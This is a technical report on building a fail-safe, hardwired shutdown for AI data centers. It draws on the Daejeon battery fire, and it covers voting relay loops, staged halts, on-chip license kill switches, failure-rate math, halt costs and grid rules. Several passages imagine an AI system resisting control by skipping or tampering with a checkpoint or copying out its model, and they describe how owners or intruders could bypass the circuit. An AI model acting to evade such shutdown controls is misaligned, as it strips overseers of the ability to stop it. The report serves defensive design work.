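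Accounts differed at first on whether power to the battery had been cut. One Asia Business Daily report was titled *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement*. The newspaper's later *It seemed there was no preparation for the possibility of a fire* reported that a company official had told police that workers did not cut the power to the battery components. The government's auditors later supported the official's account. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that they found contractors had not fully cut power to the battery racks or properly insulated the cable ends, and that they presumed sparks between two racks started the fire.

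The Daejeon fire is therefore stronger evidence that batteries stay dangerous after they are disconnected than that a fully disconnected battery can catch fire. The flames reignited while crews were fighting them, and The Asia Business Daily reports that crews kept the burned batteries in a water tank for two to three days in case they caught fire again. Talib (2025), in *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder*, explains that the type of cell reportedly involved can keep burning without oxygen from the air. She adds that surge currents during disconnection may trigger failures in some cells.

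Disconnecting a battery stops it from powering the computers, which is enough to stop a computation. But the cells stay charged, so firefighters still have to deal with a battery that may burn or give them a shock. Opening a suitable breaker is much less risky than removing live cables by hand, so the contractors' accident is not a good argument against including batteries in an EPO.

Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire* (2026) reports that a South Korean government committee approved new requirements on December 3, including mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing and moving major data center equipment.

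The auditors also criticized the staff's response to the fire. The site's fire manual called for early measures such as cutting power to the computer room, but staff did not take them before firefighters arrived. Staff also asked the firefighters to avoid using water. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) says staff were worried about damaging the computer network. Five months before the fire, an official had refused a fire safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone.

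The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times the data center's estimate of 59.7 billion. Cutting the power earlier might not have prevented most of the damage, since the batteries were already burning. But the staff still tried to protect the computers, even though there was a fire in the room and they had written instructions to cut the power.

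## A design for an AI facility that halts when a signal is lost

In the Daejeon fire, cutting the power depended on staff deciding to act, and they had not done so when firefighters arrived. A facility could instead run its processors only while someone keeps giving permission, so that they stop if no one acts. The design below is this report's own illustration. Its electrical parts are well established, but it does not describe any existing facility.

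The example is a training facility with 100 megawatts of processors. At Microsoft's figure of about 1.36 megawatts per row, they fill 74 rows of racks. Unlike Microsoft's halls, the facility has UPSs and two power paths to each row, either of which can power the whole row. Stopping a row requires opening one breaker on each path, so the facility has 148 row breakers.

### The holding circuit

The holding signal is a small direct current in a pair of wires running from a control panel to the electrical rooms. There it powers undervoltage releases that hold the row breakers closed. These breakers are downstream of the UPSs.

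Because the row breakers cut power downstream of the UPSs and generators, power won't reach the processors even if the UPSs go to bypass and the generators start. Rack batteries need a separate disconnect because they sit downstream of the row breakers. Each battery connects to its rack through a normally open contactor that the holding signal keeps closed. NVIDIA's power rack already has a similar interlock to protect technicians.

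The design has three loops of wire because a single loop would stop the whole facility whenever a connection worked loose. Each loop has its own route and small battery, and the releases keep their voltage while any two loops carry current. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes wiring in which each of three units has two outputs, and the outputs are joined in three pairs (A with B, B with C, and C with A). Current through any one pair is enough to hold the breakers closed.

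Wires that touch accidentally could imitate the signal, so each loop has a switch contact in both its outgoing and its return wire. If a short bypasses one contact, the other can still break the loop.

An immediate halt goes like this:

1. At least two loops lose current because someone pressed an emergency button or the wiring failed.
2. The releases lose their voltage, and springs open the row breakers.
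3. The contactors disconnect the rack batteries.
4. The capacitors in the racks run down in less than a tenth of a second, and the processors stop.
5. The breakers stay open even if the signal comes back.

A grid failure does not trigger this sequence, because the loops have their own batteries. The facility would keep running on its UPSs and generators like any other data center. An owner who wanted a grid failure to stop it too could add to each loop a contact that stays closed only while utility voltage is present.

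Someone has to reset each breaker by hand to restart the facility, because the design leaves out the motors that can close breakers remotely. If a team needs two minutes per breaker, one team would take about five hours and four teams a little over an hour. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests a comparable rule for large energy systems, in which people keep a physical shutdown that no cyberattack alone can bypass, and two people must authenticate themselves physically before a restart.

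Stopping should be possible from a distance, though. Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff* reproduces an older security control under which organizations must be able to cut power to malfunctioning equipment without sending anyone near it. At the highest security level, they must also protect the shutoff from accidental or unauthorized use.

### What stays on

Very little heat remains once the processors stop. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles* puts the power of AI racks at about 120 to several hundred kilowatts. If a 230-kilowatt rack contains 200 kilograms of copper that is 30°C hotter than the coolant, the copper holds about 2.3 megajoules of excess heat, which the rack would produce in ten seconds of running. A few minutes of pumping would easily remove it.

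The better reason to keep the pumps running is that a breaker may stick closed and leave its row live. That row would still need cooling, because a rack drawing 230 kilowatts would warm 50 liters of standing water by 30°C in under half a minute. The cooling should therefore stay on until meters show no current in any row and the coolant has returned to a normal temperature. A fixed timer would be simpler, but it could cut cooling to a row that was still running.

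Storage needs power because a sudden loss can interrupt a write or erase data not yet saved to disk, and because investigators may want to read the stored data. Fire detection has to stay on because the batteries are still charged and could catch fire, and people need light to check the breakers. The logs should record which loop opened first and when each row's current reached zero, so that staff can confirm that the halt worked.

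These loads need their own UPS and distribution, in rooms separate from the processors. The facility then has two shutdown circuits with different effects.

| Equipment | Holding signal lost | EPO pressed in the processor room |
|---|---|---|
| Processors and rack batteries | Off | Off |
| Coolant pumps | On until the rows are dead and cool | Depends on how the local authority reads the code |
| Room ventilation | On | Off, with dampers closed |
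| Storage, in its own room | On | On, if it is in a separate zone |
| Fire detection and lighting | On | On |
| Logs and meters, outside the room | On | On |

An emergency power-off (EPO) stops the ventilation to contain smoke, but a halt for any other reason doesn't need to. Losing the holding signal should therefore not operate the EPO, though pressing the EPO should also break the holding loops.

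### An immediate cut or a staged halt

An immediate cut destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between saves. It also leaves thousands of computers in an unknown condition. A staged halt avoids most of this by taking a few minutes:

1. When permission expires, a hardware timer starts, and relays cut power to the routers that connect the facility to the outside world.
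2. Software saves a checkpoint over the internal network.
3. Software reduces the load gradually, which is easier on the power equipment and the grid.
4. After five minutes the timer opens the loops to the breakers, whatever the software has done.

Five minutes should be enough to save a training checkpoint before the facility halts. For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters and 14 bytes of training state per parameter would have a 28-terabyte checkpoint. Storage that writes 500 gigabytes per second would save it in 56 seconds.

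The facility disconnects the network first so that nothing can send out a copy of the model or its instructions during the save. This step should be hardwired too, since an intruder who controls the routers could make them ignore a command to disconnect.

The staged halt gives up certainty about what happens during those five minutes. The processors are still running, and saving the checkpoint and ramping down both depend on software that an attacker or the AI system itself may control. That software could skip the checkpoint or save one that contains something harmful. It could not extend the five minutes if the timer is a simple relay with no connection to the computers. Each loop has its own timer because a timer can also fail.

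The design therefore offers both a staged halt and an immediate one. An expired permission starts the staged halt, because the most likely cause is a forgotten renewal. An emergency button wired downstream of the timers cuts the power at once, so a stuck timer would delay a staged halt but not an immediate one.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, which suit automatic measures with a quick reset, from an AI system that is actively resisting control. Lifting the measures against such a system before removing the threat leaves the original problem in place. For the same reason, staff should examine a checkpoint saved during a staged halt, or go back to an earlier one, before they resume training.

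### Who keeps the signal going

The loops in the building carry a continuous current, but the permission to keep them closed need not be continuous. *Resourced Authority*, a paper on governing AI agents, separates a slow process that grants permission from a fast local one that enforces it. The same division works here, with an on-site panel that holds the loops closed as long as it has a valid permission. The design must also specify who supplies that permission.

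| Who maintains the signal | Time from decision to halt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in a control room | Seconds | They work for the owner and may be reluctant to stop |
| People who renew a timer every 8 hours | Up to 8 hours, 4 on average | Renewal becomes a habit |
| Several key holders | Depends on the renewal period | Absences, or pressure on the holders |
| An outside body | Hours or days | Communication failures, and disputes over its power |

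The times in the last three rows assume that people stop renewing permission. Any of them could also have a button that withdraws permission immediately, but a button that sends a "stop" message over a long line needs that line to work. Refusing to renew is slower but works even if the line is down.

The number of keys needed to run the facility determines how many holders must refuse before it stops. If five people hold keys and the panel needs all five, any one of them can stop the facility. If it needs four, two must refuse, and if it needs three, three must refuse. If the holders renew daily and each independently misses a renewal 1% of the time, a panel that needs five keys would halt the facility by mistake about every 20 days. One that needs four would do so about every 2.8 years, and one that needs three about every 280 years. Four of five seems a reasonable compromise, although a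 shared problem such as a phone network failure could keep several holders from renewing at once.

Automatic renewal would avoid most of these mistakes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licenses for chips, suggests that approvals could be automatic under normal conditions and that the authority could deny them in high-risk ones. But the facility would then keep running unless somebody stepped in. In effect, automatic renewal turns a de-energize-to-trip system back into an energize-to-trip one, even though the wiring has not changed. A person should therefore have to act for each renewal.

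An outside body could sign each permission cryptographically, and the panel would check the signature. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the signing key is the real authority, and that the key could belong to a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholders. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly write that the party with technical control of a kill switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Whether any outside body has the legal authority to control permissions this way is a separate question.

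### Keeping the circuit off the building's network

Data centers use computer networks to monitor and control their cooling, breakers and generators. Sending the holding signal over the same network would be cheaper than running three loops of wire, but anyone who took over the network could forge the signal and keep the processors running. The people trying to stop an AI system might also be relying on computers it could reach.

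The Triton malware, discovered in 2017, was designed to manipulate the controllers that shut down industrial plants. A hardwired loop of contacts and relays has no software to infect, so an attacker needs physical access to defeat it.

Staff still need to see the state of the loops on their screens, and the panel can report it through a one-way link that only sends data out. The outside body's signed permissions are harder to isolate, because the panel has to receive them. A staff member could carry them to the panel on a storage device, or a dedicated receiver could accept only short signed messages. Either would give an attacker far fewer ways to reach the panel than a general network connection.

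An owner might allow network commands to open the loops but never to close them. A monitoring program could then stop the facility within seconds of detecting a problem. An intruder could also stop it, but would gain only the ability to cause an outage, which an intruder in the cooling controls already has.

### How often it would fail

Engineers estimate the chance of a failure on demand from two numbers: λ, the rate at which a part develops a hidden fault that would prevent a stop, and *T*, the time between tests. A part that fails at a random moment stays broken for half the test interval on average before a test reveals it. For one channel, with λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the average probability of failure on demand is

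$$\text{PFD}_{\text{one}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{10^{-6} \times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 0.0044$$

or about one demand in 230. Here a channel is one loop with its contacts and relays.

With two-out-of-three voting, two channels must fail before the system does. The chance that a particular pair has failed by time *t* is about (λ*t*)², and its average over the test interval is (λ*T*)²/3. There are three pairs, so

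$$\text{PFD}_{\text{2 of 3}} \approx 3 \times \frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3} = (\lambda T)^2 \approx 0.000077$$

or one demand in 13,000. This looks like a 57-fold improvement, but it assumes that the channels fail independently. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, add a term for the fraction β of failures with a shared cause:

$$\text{PFD} \approx [(1-\beta)\lambda T]^2 + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

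At a β of 10%, the result is 0.000062 + 0.000438 = 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 demands. The improvement over one channel shrinks to about ninefold. Common causes account for 87% of the remaining risk, as they do in Lundteigen and Rausand's example.

Spurious trips follow the same pattern. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, points out that the industrial safety standard IEC 61511 tells designers to set a maximum spurious trip rate but gives no formula for calculating one. For two-out-of-three voting, Ye derives the same spurious trip formula as Lundteigen and Rausand, which for independent channels reduces to

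$$\text{rate} \approx 6\lambda_s^2 R$$

where λ*s* is the rate at which one channel opens falsely and *R* is the repair time. Suppose each channel opens falsely once in 100,000 hours (11 years) and takes 24 hours to repair. The formula gives one spurious halt in 7,900 years. With 10% shared causes, that falls to 113 years.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand, independent | Failure on demand, 10% shared | Years between spurious trips, independent | Years between spurious trips, 10% shared |
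|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 11 | 11 |
| Two channels, either can stop | 0.000026 | 0.00046 | 6 | 6 |
| Three channels, two must open | 0.000077 | 0.00050 | 7,900 | 113 |

Once common-cause failures are included, the two-channel arrangement is barely better than voting at stopping on demand. Voting is the better choice if the owner also wants to avoid false halts, but while β is 10%, it can't improve either measure much beyond tenfold. To do better, the designer has to reduce β, for example by using relays from different makers and having different people maintain them.

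Testing more often helps as much as adding hardware. One channel tested monthly has a failure probability of about 0.00037, lower than that of three channels tested yearly. Testing three channels monthly lowers the probability to 0.00004. Voting makes these tests easy because a technician can open one loop while the other two hold the breakers closed.

A fault that opens a loop shows up at once because that loop disagrees with the others, which is why repair time matters so much for spurious trips. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out the fuller formulas from the standard IEC 61508-6, which also include dangerous faults that monitoring detects before the next test.

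Repairs can undo the benefit. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand, leaving a two-channel system out of service for a month after each hidden failure adds 57 times as much risk as the undiscovered failures do. If staff at the AI facility bypassed the holding circuit for one week a year, the circuit would be unavailable 1.9% of the time, and the choice between one, two and three channels would hardly matter.

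The loops are only part of the system. Lundteigen and Rausand add the failure probabilities of the sensing, logic and final parts. Here the final parts are 148 breakers. If each has the same 0.0044 chance of sticking, there is a 48% chance that at least one row keeps running after the signal is lost. That row would have just over 1% of the facility's processors. Leaving it running may be acceptable in a fire, but the facility would not have fully halted.

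The remedy is to put undervoltage releases on the UPS output breakers as well, so that each row loses power if either its own breaker or the one upstream opens. With a shared fraction (β) of 10%, the chance that any row stays live falls to about 7%. With breakers of different designs and a β of 2%, it falls below 2%. These figures assume that faults affect only one pair of breakers at a time. The Salem reactor's two breakers failed together because of improper maintenance, and the same neglect here could affect every breaker in the building. Staff should therefore check the row currents after any halt and cut the supply to any stuck breaker by hand.

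### Licenses inside the chip

A holding circuit stops only the processors in its own building. For chips that someone might steal or move, researchers have proposed putting a similar mechanism in the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses that act as temporary passwords, each unlocking a set amount of computation. When a license runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another.

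The reasoning is the same as for de-energize-to-trip systems. A chip's owner can block a "stop" command from reaching it, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls a license that can expire the only reliable remote off switch.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Thousands of small security blocks sit among the chip's ordinary circuits, and each controls some simple function that the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data. A block works as follows:

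1. It starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

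The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old license. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100. The large number of blocks is the main defense, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control, and then do the same on every other chip.

A chip that loses power comes back with no allowance, so it can't resume work without new permission. In a facility with a holding circuit, this would add a second barrier to restarting. But the allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, so one sized for a day at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of that speed.

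Licenses would also expire far too slowly in an emergency. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop legitimate work, whereas the holding circuit can act in under a second. Someone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licenses, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of them could disable the chips permanently. To counter these risks, Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign.

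By 2026 nobody had publicly shown a working chip of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms and puts hardware off-switches in the "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. It puts multi-party control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative". Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which such licenses depend on, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

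Some of the components already exist. According to Ansari, the H100 can verify its own firmware, prove its identity to a remote computer and count its operations. The counters are meant for debugging and software can access them, so they would not withstand a determined attacker. Intel has sold Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features by license. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that most hardware does not yet support complete governance through the chip.

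US legislation has concentrated on where chips are. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill that would also stop chips from starting up without a proper export license. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors, is narrower. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the March 2026 version would require exported chips to have a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them illegally, and periodic inspections could satisfy this requirement.

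Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in November the bill was still being considered for the annual defense bill. Foster said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that they could implement the tracking. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has already developed software that shows operators roughly where its Blackwell chips are. Location tracking alone doesn't stop a chip, but a license system could use the same identity checks.

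### Engineering objections

NVIDIA opposes kill switches in its processors, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they would create single points of failure and be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

This is a strong argument against a secret or remote control in every chip, since one stolen key could disable hospital scanners as well as AI clusters. It is weaker against a circuit that the owner knows about, limited to one building and with no network connection. Three loops also avoid a single point of failure in the wiring. But if an outside body signs the permissions, attackers could try to steal its key, so the objection applies to that part of the design. Giving each facility its own key would limit the damage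 from a theft.

Anyone with access to the electrical rooms can also defeat the circuit. A technician could connect a release directly to a battery, and its breaker would stay closed whatever happened to the signal. The design protects against faults, forgetfulness and remote attackers, but not against an owner determined to keep the facility running. Seals and surprise inspections would make tampering easier to detect. Ansari likewise recommends chips that reveal tampering, since making it impossible is too much to ask.

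Data centers also change constantly, and each new battery or feed could bypass the circuit. A breaker with an undervoltage release will not close unless the release is powered, so an installer who forgets to connect the holding signal finds out immediately, when the row won't start. With a shunt trip, the same mistake would stay hidden because the row would run normally. Neither device helps if the installer uses an ordinary breaker with no release, so someone still has to compare each new power source with the drawings and test it.

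Operators may reasonably object that cutting 100 megawatts is a crude response to one misbehaving program. Feldgoise and colleagues note that interventions range from disconnecting a single chip to disconnecting a data center, and broader ones cause more disruption. Software should usually act first. The owner could also give each hall its own set of loops, so a problem in one hall leaves the others running. This would add more relays to test and more chances to stop the wrong hall, and stopping a program that spans several halls would require halting each one.

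Finally, the holding circuit needs full tests, which owners of ordinary data centers have reason to postpone. A training cluster is easier to test because it has no outside users. Its operators can save a checkpoint, open the loops and check whether every row loses power. The test interrupts training for several hours, mostly because operators must reset breakers and restart computers, but it covers the whole path from the panel to the processors.

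## What the design would cost

The parts of a holding circuit are cheap compared with the processors they switch off. The larger cost is idle time, because every full test, false halt and real halt leaves a building full of expensive computers unused for hours. The loss depends on whether the computers were training a model or running one for users.

### What a training run loses

A training run adjusts a model in small steps, which all the processors normally take together, so if one processor fails, the whole run stops and goes back to its last checkpoint. The checkpoint contains the model, the optimizer state (running totals that guide the next adjustment) and the run's place in the training data.

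Saving a checkpoint takes time, and so does redoing unsaved work. If δ is the time a save takes, τ the time between saves and *M* the mean time between interruptions, the share of time lost to both is roughly

$$\frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

The second term assumes that an interruption destroys half an interval's work on average. Saving less often shrinks the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

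$$\tau \approx \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

Engineers call this the Young/Daly rule, after papers published in 1974 and 2006. With a one-minute save and an interruption every three hours, τ is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The run then loses about 5% of its time to saving and another 5% to redoing work. The exact spacing isn't critical, since doubling it to 38 minutes raises the total loss only from 10.5% to about 13%.

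When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, the job was interrupted roughly every three hours. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on diagnosing such failures, cites 419 interruptions in 54 days. Larger clusters have more parts that can fail. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, cites measurements showing that the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs for jobs that use more than 32.

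| Training cluster | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 504 GPUs | 56 hours |
| 16,384 GPUs (Llama 3, 2024) | 3.1 hours |
| About 32,000 GPUs (Meta) | 2.6 hours |
| About 100,000 GPUs (Meta) | 18 minutes |

The first row comes from *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The last two come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Meta engineers Salpekar, Varma and colleagues. The paper reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on the 32,000-GPU job, or one every 2.6 hours if each server holds eight GPUs. The 18-minute figure is less certain because the paper calls it an estimate in one place and production data in another, and because the figure implies nearly three times as many failures as the 32,000-GPU rate would predict.

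Restarting the whole job at 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. The Young/Daly rule ignores restart time, so it no longer gives the best spacing here. *SPARe* quotes a formula that includes it, written here with *R* for the restart time:

$$\tau = \delta + \sqrt{\delta^2 + 2\delta(M + R)}$$

For a one-minute save, this gives about 8.5 minutes, where the simpler rule gives 6.

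Meta's solution is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a full copy of the model. When one replica fails, the others keep training, and the failed replica later copies the current state from a healthy one. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, which raised effective training time to 80%.

Replicas don't help if every processor loses power at once, because no processor is left to copy from. The run would have to restart from the last checkpoint in permanent storage. Meta writes one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at roughly 20 seconds a step, so a sudden power cut would destroy about 17 minutes of work on average.

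Meta also places its replicas in different buildings. If a holding circuit stopped only one building, the run could continue in the others with less capacity. This reduces the loss from a local halt, but to stop the whole run, the holding signal would have to cover every building that runs the job.

The assumption that a stop loses half the work done between saves holds up fairly well in practice. In 23 abnormal stops on the 504-GPU cluster, the average loss was 0.98 hours, and one phase of the training saved every 2.2 hours. Operators who deliberately stopped a run soon after a save lost only 3 to 6 minutes of work, while some unexpected failures lost 2 to 3 hours.

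### The price of one halt

Suppose a halt leaves 100,000 processors idle for six hours, and their time is worth $2 an hour each:

$$100{,}000 \times \$2 \times 6 = \$1.2\ \text{million}$$

Both the price and the duration are assumptions. Six hours allows about five hours for one team to reset the design's 148 breakers by hand, and one hour to restart the computers and the training run. The one-hour figure is a guess, because software restart times vary widely. With its own modified communication software, Meta needs about 200 seconds to reconnect 98,000 GPUs. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 GPUs, and adds that each GPU may need to reload hundreds of gigabytes of data.

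An immediate cut would destroy 17 minutes of work. At $200,000 an hour, that would add about $56,000, less than 5% of the cost of the halt. A staged halt avoids most of that loss but uses five minutes of processor time, worth about $17,000. It saves roughly $40,000, but this matters less than being gentler on the computers and the grid.

The cheapest way to reduce the cost is to reset the breakers faster. With four teams instead of one, the work takes about 75 minutes, which saves roughly $740,000 per halt.

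A company that rents its processors would pay this cost directly, since it would be billed for hours it could not use. A company that owns them would mainly lose six hours, and would save about $30,000 in electricity if power costs $50 per megawatt-hour. The delay could still matter to a company racing a competitor, but six hours is short compared with the time large training runs already lose. Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3–5% of its time to interruptions and other causes, equivalent to 11 to 18 days a year.

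### Why stopping a service is different

When an AI service stops, its users and any software that depends on it lose access at once. A checkpoint doesn't help much, because most requests are short and users want answers right away. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organizations to plan for one.

If the same 100,000 processors each earned $4 an hour answering requests, a six-hour halt would cost their owner $2.4 million in sales. Customers would also lose money, possibly much more, but the owner has little reason to count their losses unless a contract requires compensation.

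Owners of online services usually limit such losses by sending requests to another site. Suppose a service runs at five sites, each using 80% of its capacity. If one stops, the other four can handle all the requests by running at full capacity, and users may notice only slower answers. This works well after a fire or a false halt. But if someone stopped the site because the model was causing harm, rerouting would defeat the halt by letting the same model continue at the other four.

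The owner could reroute requests to an older model instead. Users would get worse answers, but many could keep working. The older model would have to be ready on spare processors, or users would wait while it loaded. The routing software would also need different rules for different kinds of halt, because a cooling failure is no reason to withdraw the newer model.

If no older model is acceptable, all five sites have to stop. At the same assumed prices, the owner would lose $12 million in sales over six hours. The owner would then have a stronger motive to delay the halt than the owner of a training cluster would.

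### The Northern Virginia load loss of July 2024

A sudden halt also affects the grid, which must continuously match generation to demand. The best-documented case of a large group of data centers suddenly leaving the grid occurred in Northern Virginia, although their computers kept running on backup power.

At about 7:00 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and caused a permanent fault. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs what followed. It comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid.

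Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so equipment automatically reconnects a line after one. This line's controls were set to try reconnecting it three times at each end. Because the fault was permanent, the attempts caused more faults, six in total within 82 seconds. The protection equipment worked correctly and cleared each one within 42 to 66 milliseconds. During the faults, voltage in the affected area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

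About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all from data centers. Their own controls, rather than utility equipment, had disconnected them from the grid and moved them to backup power, as their owners intended.

Most of the lasting loss came with the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. It triggered dip-counting controls at some sites, and about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected and stayed off for hours. Sites with ordinary battery UPSs could return within moments of the voltage recovering. Dip-counting controls and diesel rotary UPSs, which combine a flywheel with an engine, typically need someone to transfer the load back by hand.

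With less demand, the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down. Neither rise threatened reliability. NERC was more concerned about what would happen as data centers grew, because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants but not for the loss of this much demand.

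PJM reports a similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025, and then the much larger one in July 2026. After the July 2026 loss, PJM brought generation and demand back within its control limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 that NERC's standards allow.

### What grid operators now require

Regulators have responded mainly with ride-through rules, which require large computing sites to stay connected during brief voltage disturbances. On July 9, the Texas utility commission approved the *Large Computational Load Ride-Through Requirements* (2026) from ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid. They took effect on August 1. PJM has asked federal regulators to approve similar rules. The table compares the Texas limits with those in PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated September.

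| Voltage at the site, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected, Texas | Minimum time connected, PJM draft |
|---|---|---|
| 110–120% | 1 second | 1 second |
| 90–110% | No limit | No limit |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 35–50% | 0.25 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds | 0.25 seconds |

Each of the 2024 dips was short enough that either set of rules would have required sites to stay connected. A site may draw less power during a deep dip, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The PJM draft also bars sites from disconnecting just because a set number of dips has occurred. If equipment limits make such a cutoff necessary, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds.

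In Texas, a site that fails to ride through a disturbance has to investigate and fix the cause. ERCOT can also disconnect the site if its continued operation poses an imminent risk to the grid. Sites that were operating or far enough along by November 14, 2025, are exempt. Some industrial customers and cryptocurrency firms argued that ERCOT had no authority over electricity customers, but the commission approved the rules anyway.

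National standards are at an earlier stage. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (May 2026) set out seven "essential actions" for grid companies. The companies had to report their progress, but the actions are voluntary. One is to collect the maximum rate at which each site raises or lowers its demand. Another is to study what happens if a large amount of computing load disappears, including when customers disconnect it themselves.

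In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The proposed standards passed a final industry ballot by mid-October and would cover computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). PJM expects NERC's own ride-through limits to follow in 2027.

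Ride-through rules don't prohibit a deliberate halt. PJM's draft forbids "involuntary block loss of load" during voltage disturbances, whereas a deliberate halt is voluntary and usually happens at normal voltage. If the owner also wanted a grid failure to stop the facility, the contact that senses utility voltage would need a delay longer than the limits in the table. Otherwise, a routine dip could halt the site and break the rules.

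### Why a gigawatt site may need a ramp

Losing the example facility's 100 megawatts of demand would be a small change for a large grid. A gigawatt site would remove ten times as much, but that is still less than Virginia lost in 2024 without serious trouble, so a large, healthy grid could probably handle an immediate halt at one such site. The effect on local voltage could be more serious, especially if nearby lines were already strained.

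Several sites stopping together would be more dangerous. Texas has its own grid with limited connections to its neighbors, and ERCOT's *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (2026) reports that cascading outages become a risk when more than 3,200 megawatts of computing load in an area could trip together. If an outside body withdrew permission from four one-gigawatt sites there at once, the lost load would exceed that limit. Staggering the halts would avoid this, but the last site would run longer than the first.

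Even the possibility of a sudden loss of load has a cost. ERCOT has lowered the amount of power it allows across some groups of transmission lines, because losing load could push the flow above a safe limit. This effectively limits the output of the power plants behind those lines, according to *Engaging with Large Loads* by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid engineers. The data center's owner doesn't necessarily pay for the lost generation.

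Limits on how fast a site may change its demand are becoming more common. PJM says it will develop them, and CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) includes them for California. Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern US, already limits large loads to 20 megawatts per minute in normal operation. The example facility's five-minute staged halt would just meet that limit if its demand fell evenly from 100 megawatts to zero. At that rate, a gigawatt site would take 50 minutes to shut down, which is a long time to keep a suspect AI system running.

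The site could instead stop its processors at once and let a battery take their place on the grid. The battery would begin charging at full power and then taper off. Over a five-minute ramp from one gigawatt, it would absorb

$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{MW}}{2} \times \frac{5}{60}\ \text{h} \approx 42\ \text{MWh}$$

The battery would have to absorb about 420 megawatt-hours during a 50-minute ramp. It would have to be upstream of the row breakers so that it couldn't power the processors, and the owner would have to keep it partly empty. It would also need to charge at a full gigawatt, which would probably make it expensive. For a rare emergency, agreeing on a procedure with the grid operator would be cheaper. NERC already asks grid operators, on a voluntary basis, to set up direct communication with large computing sites.

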